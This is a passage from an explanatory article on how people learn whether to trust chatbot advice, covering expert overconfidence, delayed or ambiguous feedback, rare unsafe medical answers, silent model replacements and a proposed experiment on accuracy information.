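Maynard suggests that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others. He gives the example of a programmer who reliably catches invented function names but doesn't notice how a chatbot has shaped her view of the problem. He also cites research by Kahan and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers were more politically polarised, apparently because they used their skill to defend what they already believed. But the research he cites was not about chatbots, and Maynard calls his suggestion speculation.

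Maynard proposes testing whether people with a high need for cognition are less vigilant towards AI. The evidence so far is mildly against this, because such people were slightly harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But five short conversations can't show what happens to someone who works with a chatbot all day, which is the case that worries Maynard most.

Kubsch argues that experts' mistakes can do more harm. A pharmacist who repeats a chatbot's error lends it her authority, and her customers have good reason to believe her. In Kubsch's view, people need knowledge to catch errors, but they also have to use it.

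### When feedback arrives

The feedback in Jones and colleagues' study was immediate and unambiguous, which is rare in everyday life. They point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear. A job application could be rejected because of the chatbot that helped to write it, or for many other reasons. Questions about history, politics or relationships may never have a clear answer.

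People get better feedback when they can try advice immediately. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon sees whether it produces a sensible number. But the result can still mislead them. In Wen and colleagues' study, the students' own tests often failed to reveal that a program was faulty.

Medical advice is particularly hard to judge from experience, because a patient with a cold will recover anyway. Her recovery is about equally likely after good and bad advice, so it should not change her trust in the chatbot.

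Serious errors may also be too rare to learn from. Kubsch cites a 2026 audit in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. At those rates, someone who asks ten questions has a 40% to 75% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. But most of the answers will be fine, and nothing marks the unsafe ones.

What people learn can go out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their last experiment, so the researchers switched to GPT-5, which behaved differently in several ways. Ordinary users may not notice when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, and may go on trusting the new one because of the old one's record.

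People could be told how accurate a chatbot is instead of being left to find out from experience. In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine describe an experiment that would test whether people use such information. Participants judge whether a statement is true, then see an AI system and a human disagree about it. Some learn that the AI system is generally more accurate, some that the human is, and others learn nothing about accuracy. If people use the information sensibly, it should have the same effect whether it favours the AI system or the human. But someone with a cold still couldn't tell from an overall accuracy figure how often the chatbot is right about antibiotics.
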